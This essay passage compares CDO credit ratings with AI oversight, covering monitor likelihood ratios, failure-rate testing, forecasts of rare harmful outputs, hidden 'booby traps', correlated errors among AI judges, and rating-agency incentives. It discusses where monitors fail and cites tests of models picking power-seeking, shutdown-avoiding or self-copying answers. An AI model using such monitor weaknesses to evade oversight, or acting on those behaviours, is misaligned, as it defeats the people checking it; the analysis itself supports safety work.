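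| Unusual commands with an explanation | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| Unusual commands without an explanation | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

A monitor that passes only runs with no unusual commands has a ratio of 60. If it also passes runs whose unusual commands have an explanation, it passes 90% of safe runs and 10% of harmful ones, for a ratio of 9. No rule based on these patterns can exceed 60, because the ratio for any group of patterns is a weighted average of the ratios within it. Real transcripts contain far more patterns, but the highest ratio of any single pattern is still the limit, and a cleverer algorithm can only get closer to it.

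Suppose a manager sees only a digest, which reads "no unexplained commands" for both of the top two patterns. The digest doesn't distinguish runs with a ratio of 60 from runs with a ratio of 3.3, so the manager's best possible ratio is 9. Pollanen proves that, in general, a digest cannot separate safe runs from harmful ones better than the full transcript does. The ratio for each version of a digest is an average of the ratios for all the records that would have produced it. A status display built from digests cannot do better than the digests. For the same reason, pooling and tranching could not make the data on a set of mortgages more informative about a given event.

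The theorem compares the best possible use of each record, and real readers fall short of that. Someone with ten minutes may well catch more problems with a one-page digest than with 300 pages of transcript. The theorem also doesn't apply if the digest's writer gathers new evidence. For example, a model that checks whether the entries in a customer database still exist may learn something that isn't in the transcript.

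Pollanen adds another exception, which is important in finance. The ceiling applies to a fixed event, and an issuer who changes the size of a tranche changes the event. A tranche that can withstand losses of 23% on its pool will fail in different circumstances from one that can withstand 8%. With more protection, the pools that would ruin the tranche may differ so much from the others that the same data are enough to distinguish them. An issuer could therefore earn an AAA rating honestly by adding protection.

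Companies can do something similar with AI agents. It may be very hard to show that a customer-service agent will never issue a ruinous refund, but it is much easier if the payment system rejects any refund above $50. The company then needs evidence that the payment system enforces the limit and that many small refunds won't add up to a ruinous loss.

### A monitor for AI agents

Suppose that one run in 10,000 is harmful, and that a company wants its monitor's "clean" label to be wrong only once in a million times. Then π = 0.9999 and τ = 0.999999, and the precision bound gives

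Λ ≥ 999,999 × (0.0001/0.9999) ≈ 100

In a million runs, about 100 are harmful. If the monitor passes all the safe runs, it may pass only one of those 100, or 1%.

The ratio of 100 is much lower than the 10,000 for CDOs, even though the promise is a hundred times stricter, because nearly all the runs are safe to begin with. A monitor that passed every run would be right 99.99% of the time, so a company could advertise a "clean" label with 99.99% accuracy for a monitor that catches nothing. The share of harmful runs that the monitor catches is much more useful to a principal.

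The requirement also depends heavily on how common harmful runs are. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the monitor must pass no more than 0.1% of the harmful runs. The company may not know the true rate, because it learns about many harmful runs only when the monitor catches them.

A stricter monitor produces more false alarms. If this one flags 5% of safe runs to catch 99% of harmful ones, the staff will receive about 50,000 alerts per million runs, and only about one in 500 will be real. The staff, or the AI model that triages the alerts, may then fail to recognise the real ones.

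### What a clean test record is worth

To show that its monitor passes at most 1% of harmful runs, the company has to test it on runs known to be harmful. If the monitor misses each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it misses none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often ask for the largest p that would still leave a 5% chance of such a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

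For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: after n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. To support its claim of 1%, the company needs 299 harmful test runs, and the monitor must catch all of them. If the monitor misses one, the company needs about 470 runs in total.

The same rule applies to direct tests of an agent:

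| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean record can't show that. A developer who relies only on counting failures needs about three million tests to promise no more than one failure in a million uses.

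The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. A thousand tests that reword the same ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten. In finance, no AAA-rated tranche of a collateralized loan obligation (CLO), a CDO made from loans to companies, has ever lost principal, but that record comes from mostly good years. Pollanen points out that in early 2009 the assets behind such tranches covered only 85% of what they owed, down from 116%. The tranches survived because the assets recovered and the CLOs did not have to sell them in the meantime.

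In June 2020, during the pandemic, 12.5% of the CLOs that reported results had AAA tranches that failed a Standard & Poor's test of whether they could withstand as many defaults as an AAA security should. Pollanen estimates that a 99.99% promise for CLOs requires a likelihood ratio of 15,000, but this assumes without much support that only 40% of candidates are good. The episodes of 2009 and 2020 are better reasons for caution than this calculation.

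### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Counting only failures discards information about how likely a model is to fail. If a model refuses a dangerous request, a pass-or-fail test records a success whether the model would refuse every time or comply once in a thousand attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured these probabilities and used them to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

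The researchers estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. One way is to collect many answers to the same prompt and count how many show the behaviour. Another is to calculate the probability of a particular harmful sentence from the probabilities the model assigns to each word it might write next. The second method can measure a probability of one in a billion without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

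The highest elicitation probability tends to rise as a developer tries more prompts, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. They converted each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the most dangerous prompts this score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to larger numbers of prompts.

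The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one in 100 million (10⁻⁸) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce a harmful answer one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in ten. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

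The main experiment covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. A version of Anthropic's Claude trained to be helpful without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts for each, and the team measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful answer. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000.

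The average error across all these forecasts was still a factor of about 50, so some of them must have missed by a lot. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the ten most dangerous, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

Many small probabilities can also add up. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

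They also tested behaviour that did not depend on anyone trying to misuse the model. They gave a Claude model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. For single questions, forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when the small test had not found any instructions that made the bad answer the likelier one.

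This method can get much more information from 1,000 prompts than the rule of three can, but it also assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, and popular models answer billions of requests a day. They drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, but real requests may be more dangerous than the test suggests, because attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail and customers find new uses for a model. Multiple-choice answers may not match what a model would do as an agent, either.

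### When buyers have the data but cannot find the problem

So far we have assumed that the reader of a record can use everything in it. In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) concluded that a seller could hide bad assets from buyers who have complete data but limited computing power.

Multiplying two numbers is much easier than recovering them from their product. Anyone can work out that 7,019 × 5,683 = 39,888,977, but finding the factors of 39,888,977 takes longer. With 1,000-digit numbers, no known method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. So whoever chose the factors knows something that others cannot work out, even though the product contains all the information they need.

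In the financial version, a seller owns assets from N classes, such as loans from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Some classes are "lemons", whose assets always default. Assets in the other classes default half the time, independently of one another. The seller knows which classes are lemons, but buyers know only that there are n lemon classes on average and 2n at most.

The seller creates M products, each backed by a pool of D assets from different classes. In the simplest design, called a binary CDO, the product pays a fixed amount unless defaults exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing. Suppose D = 400 and the threshold is 230 defaults. In a pool without bad assets, or lemons, about 200 assets default, with a standard deviation of 10, and the product fails about 0.1% of the time. If the seller puts 60 lemons into the pool, making up 15% of it, the expected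 number of defaults rises to 230 and the product fails about 48% of the time.

If the seller mixes the assets at random, the lemons spread thinly across all the pools and do little damage. A dishonest seller concentrates them in some pools, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. All the pools are public, so buyers could in principle check every possible set of lemon classes for a group of pools that contains suspiciously many of them. With 1,000 classes and up to 20 lemons, there are more than 10⁴¹ sets to check.

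The result depends on the assumption that the shortcut buyers need to find a booby trap doesn't exist. The market can be drawn as a network, with products on one side, asset classes on the other, and a line wherever a product contains an asset from a class. A booby trap is a group of products and classes with more lines between them than chance would produce. The densest subgraph assumption holds that, for certain sizes of network and trap, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell a random network from one with a trap. An algorithm is polynomial-time if its running time grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The trap must be small enough for the assumption to apply, which limits how much the seller can gain.

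Arora and colleagues measured the damage by the "lemon cost", which is how much lemons reduce the products' payout when the seller arranges them to maximize profit. The formulas below omit smaller terms, and the examples use four times as many classes as products (N/M = 4) and pools of 400 assets.

| What the buyer gets | Lemon cost without a trap | Lemon cost with a trap |
|---|---|---|
| The assets themselves | n | n |
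| Binary CDOs | n × N/(M√D), here 0.2n | n × √(N/M), here 2n |
| Senior tranches of ordinary CDOs | n × N/(MD), here 0.01n | n × √(N/(MD)), here 0.1n |

With binary CDOs, the trap makes buyers worse off than if they had bought the assets directly. In a CDO-squared made from binary CDOs, the lemon cost can rise from almost nothing to N/4, half of what the assets would normally pay. But ordinary CDOs with tranches were more common than binary ones, and the trap does less harm in them. In this example, it raises the lemon cost tenfold, but the buyer still loses only a tenth as much as from buying the assets directly.

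Unlike the sensitivity to wrong default rates and correlations, this problem exists even though buyers know all the probabilities. Publishing every transaction would not help them, and an honest seller has no simple way to prove that there is no trap. A trap becomes easier to find after the losses arrive, when buyers know which products failed, but in some versions of the model they still could not prove that the seller had planted one. Arora and colleagues designed products that resist this kind of tampering in their simple model. They present no evidence that any bank tampered with products this way before 2008, and they acknowledge that historical data might not reveal it.

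### Whether the algorithms of 2026 change this

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems helped overturn several long-standing assumptions about which computing problems are hard, so the densest subgraph assumption is worth rechecking. The best known of the overturned assumptions is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. It shows that many results that relied on the old hypothesis, including one on how hard it is to find dense groups in networks, still hold with small changes under a weaker hypothesis from 1990.

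That result concerns the hardest possible networks, but a buyer of CDOs faces a random network that may contain a trap. A problem can be very hard in the worst case and easy in a typical one, so neither the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis nor its replacement settles whether buyers could find the trap.

Fischer (2026), *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, is more relevant. With AI doing almost all the work, Fischer found a faster way to detect groups of k points that are fully connected in a certain sense. The method also speeds up some searches for dense groups. In the simplest case, the running time for n points falls from n⁴ to n³·⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, though Fischer did not try to find the best possible exponent. The running time still grows very quickly with the size of the group, so the method does not make a large trap practical to find.

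Research on closely related problems still assumes that they are hard. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026) studies groups of points that are all connected to each other and hidden in a random network. It reports that no polynomial-time algorithm is known when the group is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (Chlamtáč, October 2026) relies on a conjecture that dense groups are hard to detect in random networks.

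Nobody appears to have disproved the assumption behind the booby trap so far, but nobody has proved it either. Several well-known hypotheses were disproved within a few weeks in 2026, which makes decades of failed attempts weaker evidence than they seemed in 2012. A better algorithm would not necessarily remove the problem. Arora and colleagues expected improvements to reduce the size of the traps a seller could hide, and with it the cost to buyers.

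For AI, the result is mainly a warning that having access to data does not mean being able to check it. An auditor with every transcript may still be unable to find harmful steps spread across thousands of runs if each run looks normal. But the theorem is about a seller who arranges assets in a particular way, and it does not prove that an AI agent could hide its actions like this.

### What repeated checks can add

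A developer can learn more about an agent than the ceiling for a single transcript allows, because they can gather new evidence by rerunning the agent or searching transcripts of its real use. For example, Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities, which a single answer to each prompt could not have revealed.

A second monitor can raise the discrimination ratio a lot if it catches harmful runs that the first one misses. Suppose a monitor passes every safe run and 1% of harmful ones, for a ratio of 100. A second monitor with the same record checks the runs that the first one passed. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.01% of harmful runs get past both, and the combined ratio is 10,000, as high as the one Pollanen calculated for CDOs. If the second monitor misses half of the harmful runs that got past the first, the combined ratio is only 200. If it misses all of them, the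 ratio stays at 100.

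## Shared failures that look like independent checks

A second monitor adds little if it misses the same harmful runs as the first. People who oversee AI systems often rely on checks of this kind. For example, one model writes a program, another reviews it and a third grades the review. If all three approve, the person in charge seems to have three opinions, but may have little more than one if the models make the same mistakes. The third premise of the argument from finance to AI is that exposures which look separate fail together. Whether this holds for AI depends on how similar the models' mistakes are.

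### When two checkers miss the same faults

To measure the overlap, give each checker a 1 for every fault it misses and a 0 for every fault it catches. The error correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the two lists of numbers. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same faults. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of faults that get past both:

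P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of faults that the two checkers miss. If each misses 10%, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, the same formula as for the two bonds that each had a 10% chance of default.

| Error correlation | Faults that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
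| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

When the two checkers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second checker catches 90% of all faults but only 36% of those the first missed. Testing each checker separately would not reveal this. If one misses 10% of faults and the other misses 5%, then 0.5% of faults get past both if their errors are independent, but as many as 5% can if they are not.

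Measuring the correlation between models' errors normally requires an answer key, which a company rarely has for real work. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoided this problem by giving two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is larger than 72 and that it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. But if both accept only the false claim, this method can't distinguish them from two models that are right. On three sets of test claims, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models agreed on was false, and the models' contradictions were enough to prove only 2 to 11 percentage points of that.

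### How many judges a panel is worth

Developers also use AI models as judges, which grade other models' answers, and may combine several of them in a panel. Suppose that N judges each make errors with variance σ², and that every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

σ² × (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

For independent judges, it would be σ²/N. A panel of correlated judges is therefore only as precise as a smaller panel of independent ones, whose size is the effective number of judges:

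effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

| Judges on the panel | Effective number at ρ = 0.2 | Effective number at ρ = 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| No limit | 5 | 1.5 |

The effective number of independent judges on a panel cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges, no matter how many join. At a correlation of 0.68, ten judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones, and adding another 90 barely raises that number.

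Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 items, Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, making the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of similar accuracy when they all agreed. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these "errors" are defensible readings.

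The effective number describes the variance of an average, not the worst case. Suppose that three monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs, and that the error correlation between every pair is zero. The effective number is then three, but the misses can still overlap in different ways:

| How the misses overlap | Exactly two monitors miss a run | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|
| All three never miss the same run | 3% | 0% |
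| All three are independent | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Whenever two miss a run, so does the third | 0% | 1% |

In each row, any two monitors both miss 1% of runs, as two independent monitors would. A principal who knew only the correlations between pairs could not tell whether all three monitors miss zero, one in 1,000 or one in 100 of the harmful runs.

Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that this problem arises with any group of three or more models. Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17, or 5.2%. A one-factor statistical model, the type behind the agencies' CDO ratings, predicted 2.1% from the correlations between pairs. Its predictions were accurate for pairs of language models and got worse as the group grew. An error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail, and a few such errors among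 the 17 would change the result considerably.

Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared ignorance, because when many models guess among a few options, one of them will usually be lucky. On each of 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 science questions of the same kind, none of the models tested answered ten of them correctly.

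### The same mistakes in different models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one collection of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random wrong choices. In another, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

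Even independent models would share more wrong answers than random choice predicts, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and would fool people as well. But tempting options hardly explain the most extreme cases. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A customer who bought both as independent checkers would be like a CDO manager who bought from different issuers and got much the same mix of loans.

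Leading models from three companies also made similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, on 568 yes-or-no questions about events that had already been decided. Each error was the forecast probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research.

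This definition could account for much of the correlation. Suppose two forecasters pick probabilities at random between 30% and 70%, and half the events happen. Their errors will have a correlation of about 0.95, because both forecasts are too low whenever an event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

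Copies of a single model make many of the same mistakes even when each answers separately. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) simulated betting markets in which ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them carried about as much information as 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy working alone. Accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether the market had 5 copies or 40. The questions came from a test of common misconceptions, which may have raised the correlation.

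### Judges that give similar models higher marks

A judge can also share errors with the model it grades. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges, who had no answer key, grade 39 models' answers to thousands of difficult questions. They also gave the models the questions in multiple-choice form and measured the similarity of two models by how much more often they gave the same answer than their accuracy would produce by chance.

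Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Accuracy explains some of this, because an accurate model will tend to resemble an accurate judge. Controlling for accuracy still left a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

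Kim and colleagues showed that when an AI judge grades other models against its own answers, it accepts any wrong answer that matches its own mistake. In their tests, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong whenever they had got the question wrong themselves.

### Why models make the same mistakes

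Researchers have proposed several causes of these shared failures. The leading models learn from much of the same public text, their developers train them in similar ways, and many products are adaptations of the same base model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's output, may pass on the larger model's weaknesses. Models may also fail together because some questions are hard. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall compared with independent judges.

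Most of the evidence on why models share errors is correlational. In the larger of Kim and colleagues' two collections, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs, and models with the same architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models. Strong models make fewer errors to begin with, so this trend does not mean that more faults get past a pair of them.

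Begin and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. They compared published versions of the same models before and after preference training, in which developers train a model towards answers that people or other models have preferred. This training raised the error correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in the small version of Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a version about nine times larger. Preference training is therefore one cause of the errors that copies of a model share, but the comparison doesn't explain why models from different companies make the same mistakes. None of these studies tested whether changing what the models learned from public text would remove the shared errors.

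Agents working together can also reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) calls "conformity bias". The paper distinguishes this from "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. Hiding the first checker's verdict from the second should reduce conformity bias, but it would not help if both checkers tend to miss the same problems.

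### How much a different checker helps

Choosing models from different families usually lowers the error correlation. The last two columns below apply the effective-number formula to a panel of ten.

| Study | Correlation within a model or family | Correlation across families | Ten from one model or family are worth | Ten from different families are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
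| Chen, easier questions | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.26 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Even the mixed panels are equivalent to no more than three independent judges. A lower correlation also doesn't always mean fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families 8.9%. With another type, mixed pairs did slightly worse, both accepting 8.9% of false claims, compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs.

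Accuracy made more difference. Using the first type of classifier instead of the models' written answers cut shared errors from 13.3% of false claims to 9.1%, although the errors were no less correlated. A single strong checker can beat several weak independent ones. If three independent monitors each miss 30% of faults, 2.7% get past all three, which is worse than one monitor that misses 2%. The three would also raise more false alarms, together flagging about 14% of good work if each independently flags 5%.

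In tests, real panels often did no better than their best single judge, but there were exceptions. Kohli's best single judge matched the panel of nine on one set of questions and beat it by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points on two others. Chen found that majority votes among three models of unequal quality were usually less accurate than the best of the three. But when the models were about equally good, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best single model by nearly three points. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI-written product labels, a panel of 21 judge configurations was worth only 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge.

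Company names are a poor guide to how different their models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared the writing of 38 models by compressing their responses together, because texts with shared patterns take up less space that way. On all ten benchmarks, models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer wrong answers. Panels of five models chosen for this variety gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels.

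The overlap also depends on the task. In Spiro's forecasting test, Claude's and Gemini's errors had a correlation of 0.74. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 other tasks and found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. Most of the other models were strongly correlated with one another.

These studies mostly measured ordinary mistakes, and the individual judges in Kohli's test were wrong about a third of the time. Catastrophic failures are much rarer, and two models that repeat the same myth will not necessarily both delete a database. The correlation could be lower for rare failures than for ordinary ones if each failure has its own unusual trigger, or higher if one trigger works on every model. None of these studies measured it for severe failures by AI agents, so they support the premise only for everyday errors.

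### Many users, one model

Shared errors can do damage even if nobody uses one model to check another. When many users rely on the same model or similar ones, a situation called a monoculture, a single flaw can affect all of them at once. Finance had similar shared weaknesses. An economic slump made senior tranches fail together, and many banks relied on the same insurer, AIG, for protection.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents built on one base model have a failure correlation near one, so a company should add up their risks with no reduction for diversification. This rule is cautious, because Begin and colleagues measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.83 between copies of the same model answering the same questions, and agents doing different jobs would presumably be less correlated. The rule makes more sense for events that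 reach every agent, such as a faulty update or a false report that they all read.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market for a single asset with a known true value. When AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price stayed closer to that value. The researchers then gave every AI trader false commentary claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market with only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value grew to five to seven times the gap with only random traders.

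The commentary also told the AI traders to use the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measured how well they follow instructions. It didn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better, because each market contained copies of only one. In a separate test, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to mispricing. The remaining behaviour was more correlated among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging any number of such models would reduce the variance of this behaviour by only about half. The link to capability is tentative because the test included just seven models.

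A monoculture can also harm the people that models assess. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same type of job. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly selected AI model, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been poorly qualified, in which case every firm was right to reject them.

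Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and correct. They accept that a variety of algorithms can provide more information, but point out that one system combining all of them could do at least as well, if firms could build it.

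Their argument about jobs doesn't apply to catastrophic failures, because the number of disasters isn't fixed. Their point about correction still applies, because if someone notices a flaw in a widely used model before it causes serious harm, the developer can repair it for every user at once.

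## Pressure on the measure from those it judges

A label can be wrong because the people it judges have a stake in the result and some control over it. They may pay whoever issues the label, or choose which results its readers see. They may also change what they do, or how it is measured, in ways that improve the result without reducing the risk.

These three kinds of influence need different remedies. If banks had to publish every rating they obtained, they could no longer hide the bad ones, but the agencies would still depend on the banks' fees. A publicly funded agency would not need those fees, but banks could still design securities to suit its model.

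### How a bank obtained an AAA rating

The investment bank assembling a CDO proposed a structure to one or more rating agencies and discussed the assumptions with their analysts. The sale usually depended on the rating, because the prospectus specified minimum ratings from named agencies. Banks had free access to the agencies' software, so they often knew the likely rating before they asked for it. If an agency refused to give the rating a bank wanted, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract, keep the refusal private and go to another agency.

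*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) cites testimony from two former Moody's managers about pressure from banks. Gary Witt told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that banks readily threatened to drop an agency from a deal to get their way. Eric Kolchinsky, who had headed the team for CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, recalled being able to refuse just one particularly questionable deal. The banker then got the AAA ratings from another agency.

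Testimony about pressure doesn't show how far the agencies gave in. Griffin and Tang's *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012) compared the share of each of 916 CDOs that a leading agency rated AAA with the share that the agency's own model supported. In a 2009 draft of the paper, 84% of the agency's adjustments to the model's result were upward, and on average they enlarged the AAA tranche by 12.1% of the whole deal. On a $500 million CDO, that would be about $60 million of extra AAA debt.

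The agency made the largest adjustments to the CDOs for which the model supported the least AAA debt. In the lowest fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6% on average, but the agency granted 69.4%. In the highest fifth, where the AAA share was 85.3%, the agency added almost nothing.

The agency also departed from its own definition of AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only its default standard for AA. After accounting for both departures, Griffin and Tang conclude that the average AAA tranche had only as much protection as a BBB rating required. They estimate in the draft that the AAA tranches of all 916 CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less with the lower rating.

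Insurance, extra collateral and the manager's experience did not explain the adjustments that rating analysts made to the model's results for CDOs, although analysts are supposed to use judgment and may know things about a CDO that a model leaves out. The CDOs with the largest adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades, so the model's original results were apparently the better guide.

None of this proves that fees were the reason. The president of Standard & Poor's told Congress in 2008 that the Securities and Exchange Commission had found no evidence that the firm had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang acknowledge in their draft that an examination of more than two million emails had produced little beyond a few embarrassing ones. In the best known, an analyst worried that the firm's model missed half of a deal's risk, but added that the firm would rate a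 deal even if cows had structured it.

A comparison within one agency comes closer to isolating the effect of the incentive. *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?* (Griffin and Tang, 2011) compares the division that rated new CDOs with the department that monitored them afterwards, which had different financial incentives. The ratings division made more favourable assumptions about the same CDOs. Neither changes in the collateral, nor the time between reports, nor the market's collapse in 2007 explained the difference. If the ratings division had followed the monitoring department's procedures, about a fifth of the CDOs would have had at least one AAA tranche that failed a key test.

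### Shopping for a rating

A bank can get an inflated rating even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies study the same pool and conclude that 70%, 75% and 80% of it deserves an AAA rating. The average may be right, but the bank will hire the agency that said 80%. This practice is called rating shopping. The bank gains more from it when the agencies disagree more, so it is most profitable for securities that are hard to assess.

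Benmelech and Dlugosz looked for signs that issuers had discarded less favourable ratings in some 28,000 rated tranches that CDOs had bought. A tranche with only one rating is suspicious because its issuer may have done this. After allowing for the date of issue and the type of security, they found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely than the others to be downgraded by January 2008. Among tranches initially rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points.

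In the unadjusted figures, however, tranches with one rating were downgraded less often than those with three (about 13% compared with 22%). Benmelech and Dlugosz suggest that complex securities, which are easier to misjudge, may have needed more ratings. Shopping for a single lenient agency can't explain most of the collapse, because 86% of the tranches in their data had two or three ratings.

Lenient assumptions attracted business. For CDOs backed by corporate debt, Standard & Poor's assumed that companies in different industries had no tendency to default together. Issuers could therefore often reach their target rating with less protection than other agencies would have required. This gave them a reason to choose Standard & Poor's even if its assumption was an honest mistake. In 2005, analysts at Wachovia Securities called the assumption implausible and found it unsurprising that the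 agency dominated part of the market.

Griffin and colleagues found that the agencies also adjusted their ratings towards each other's. Investors accepted lower interest on AAA tranches that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated, so they evidently valued the second opinion. But these tranches defaulted more often than those that only one of the two had rated. Benmelech and Dlugosz found the opposite, though their data covered mostly mortgage securities rather than CDOs and ended before many of the downgrades.

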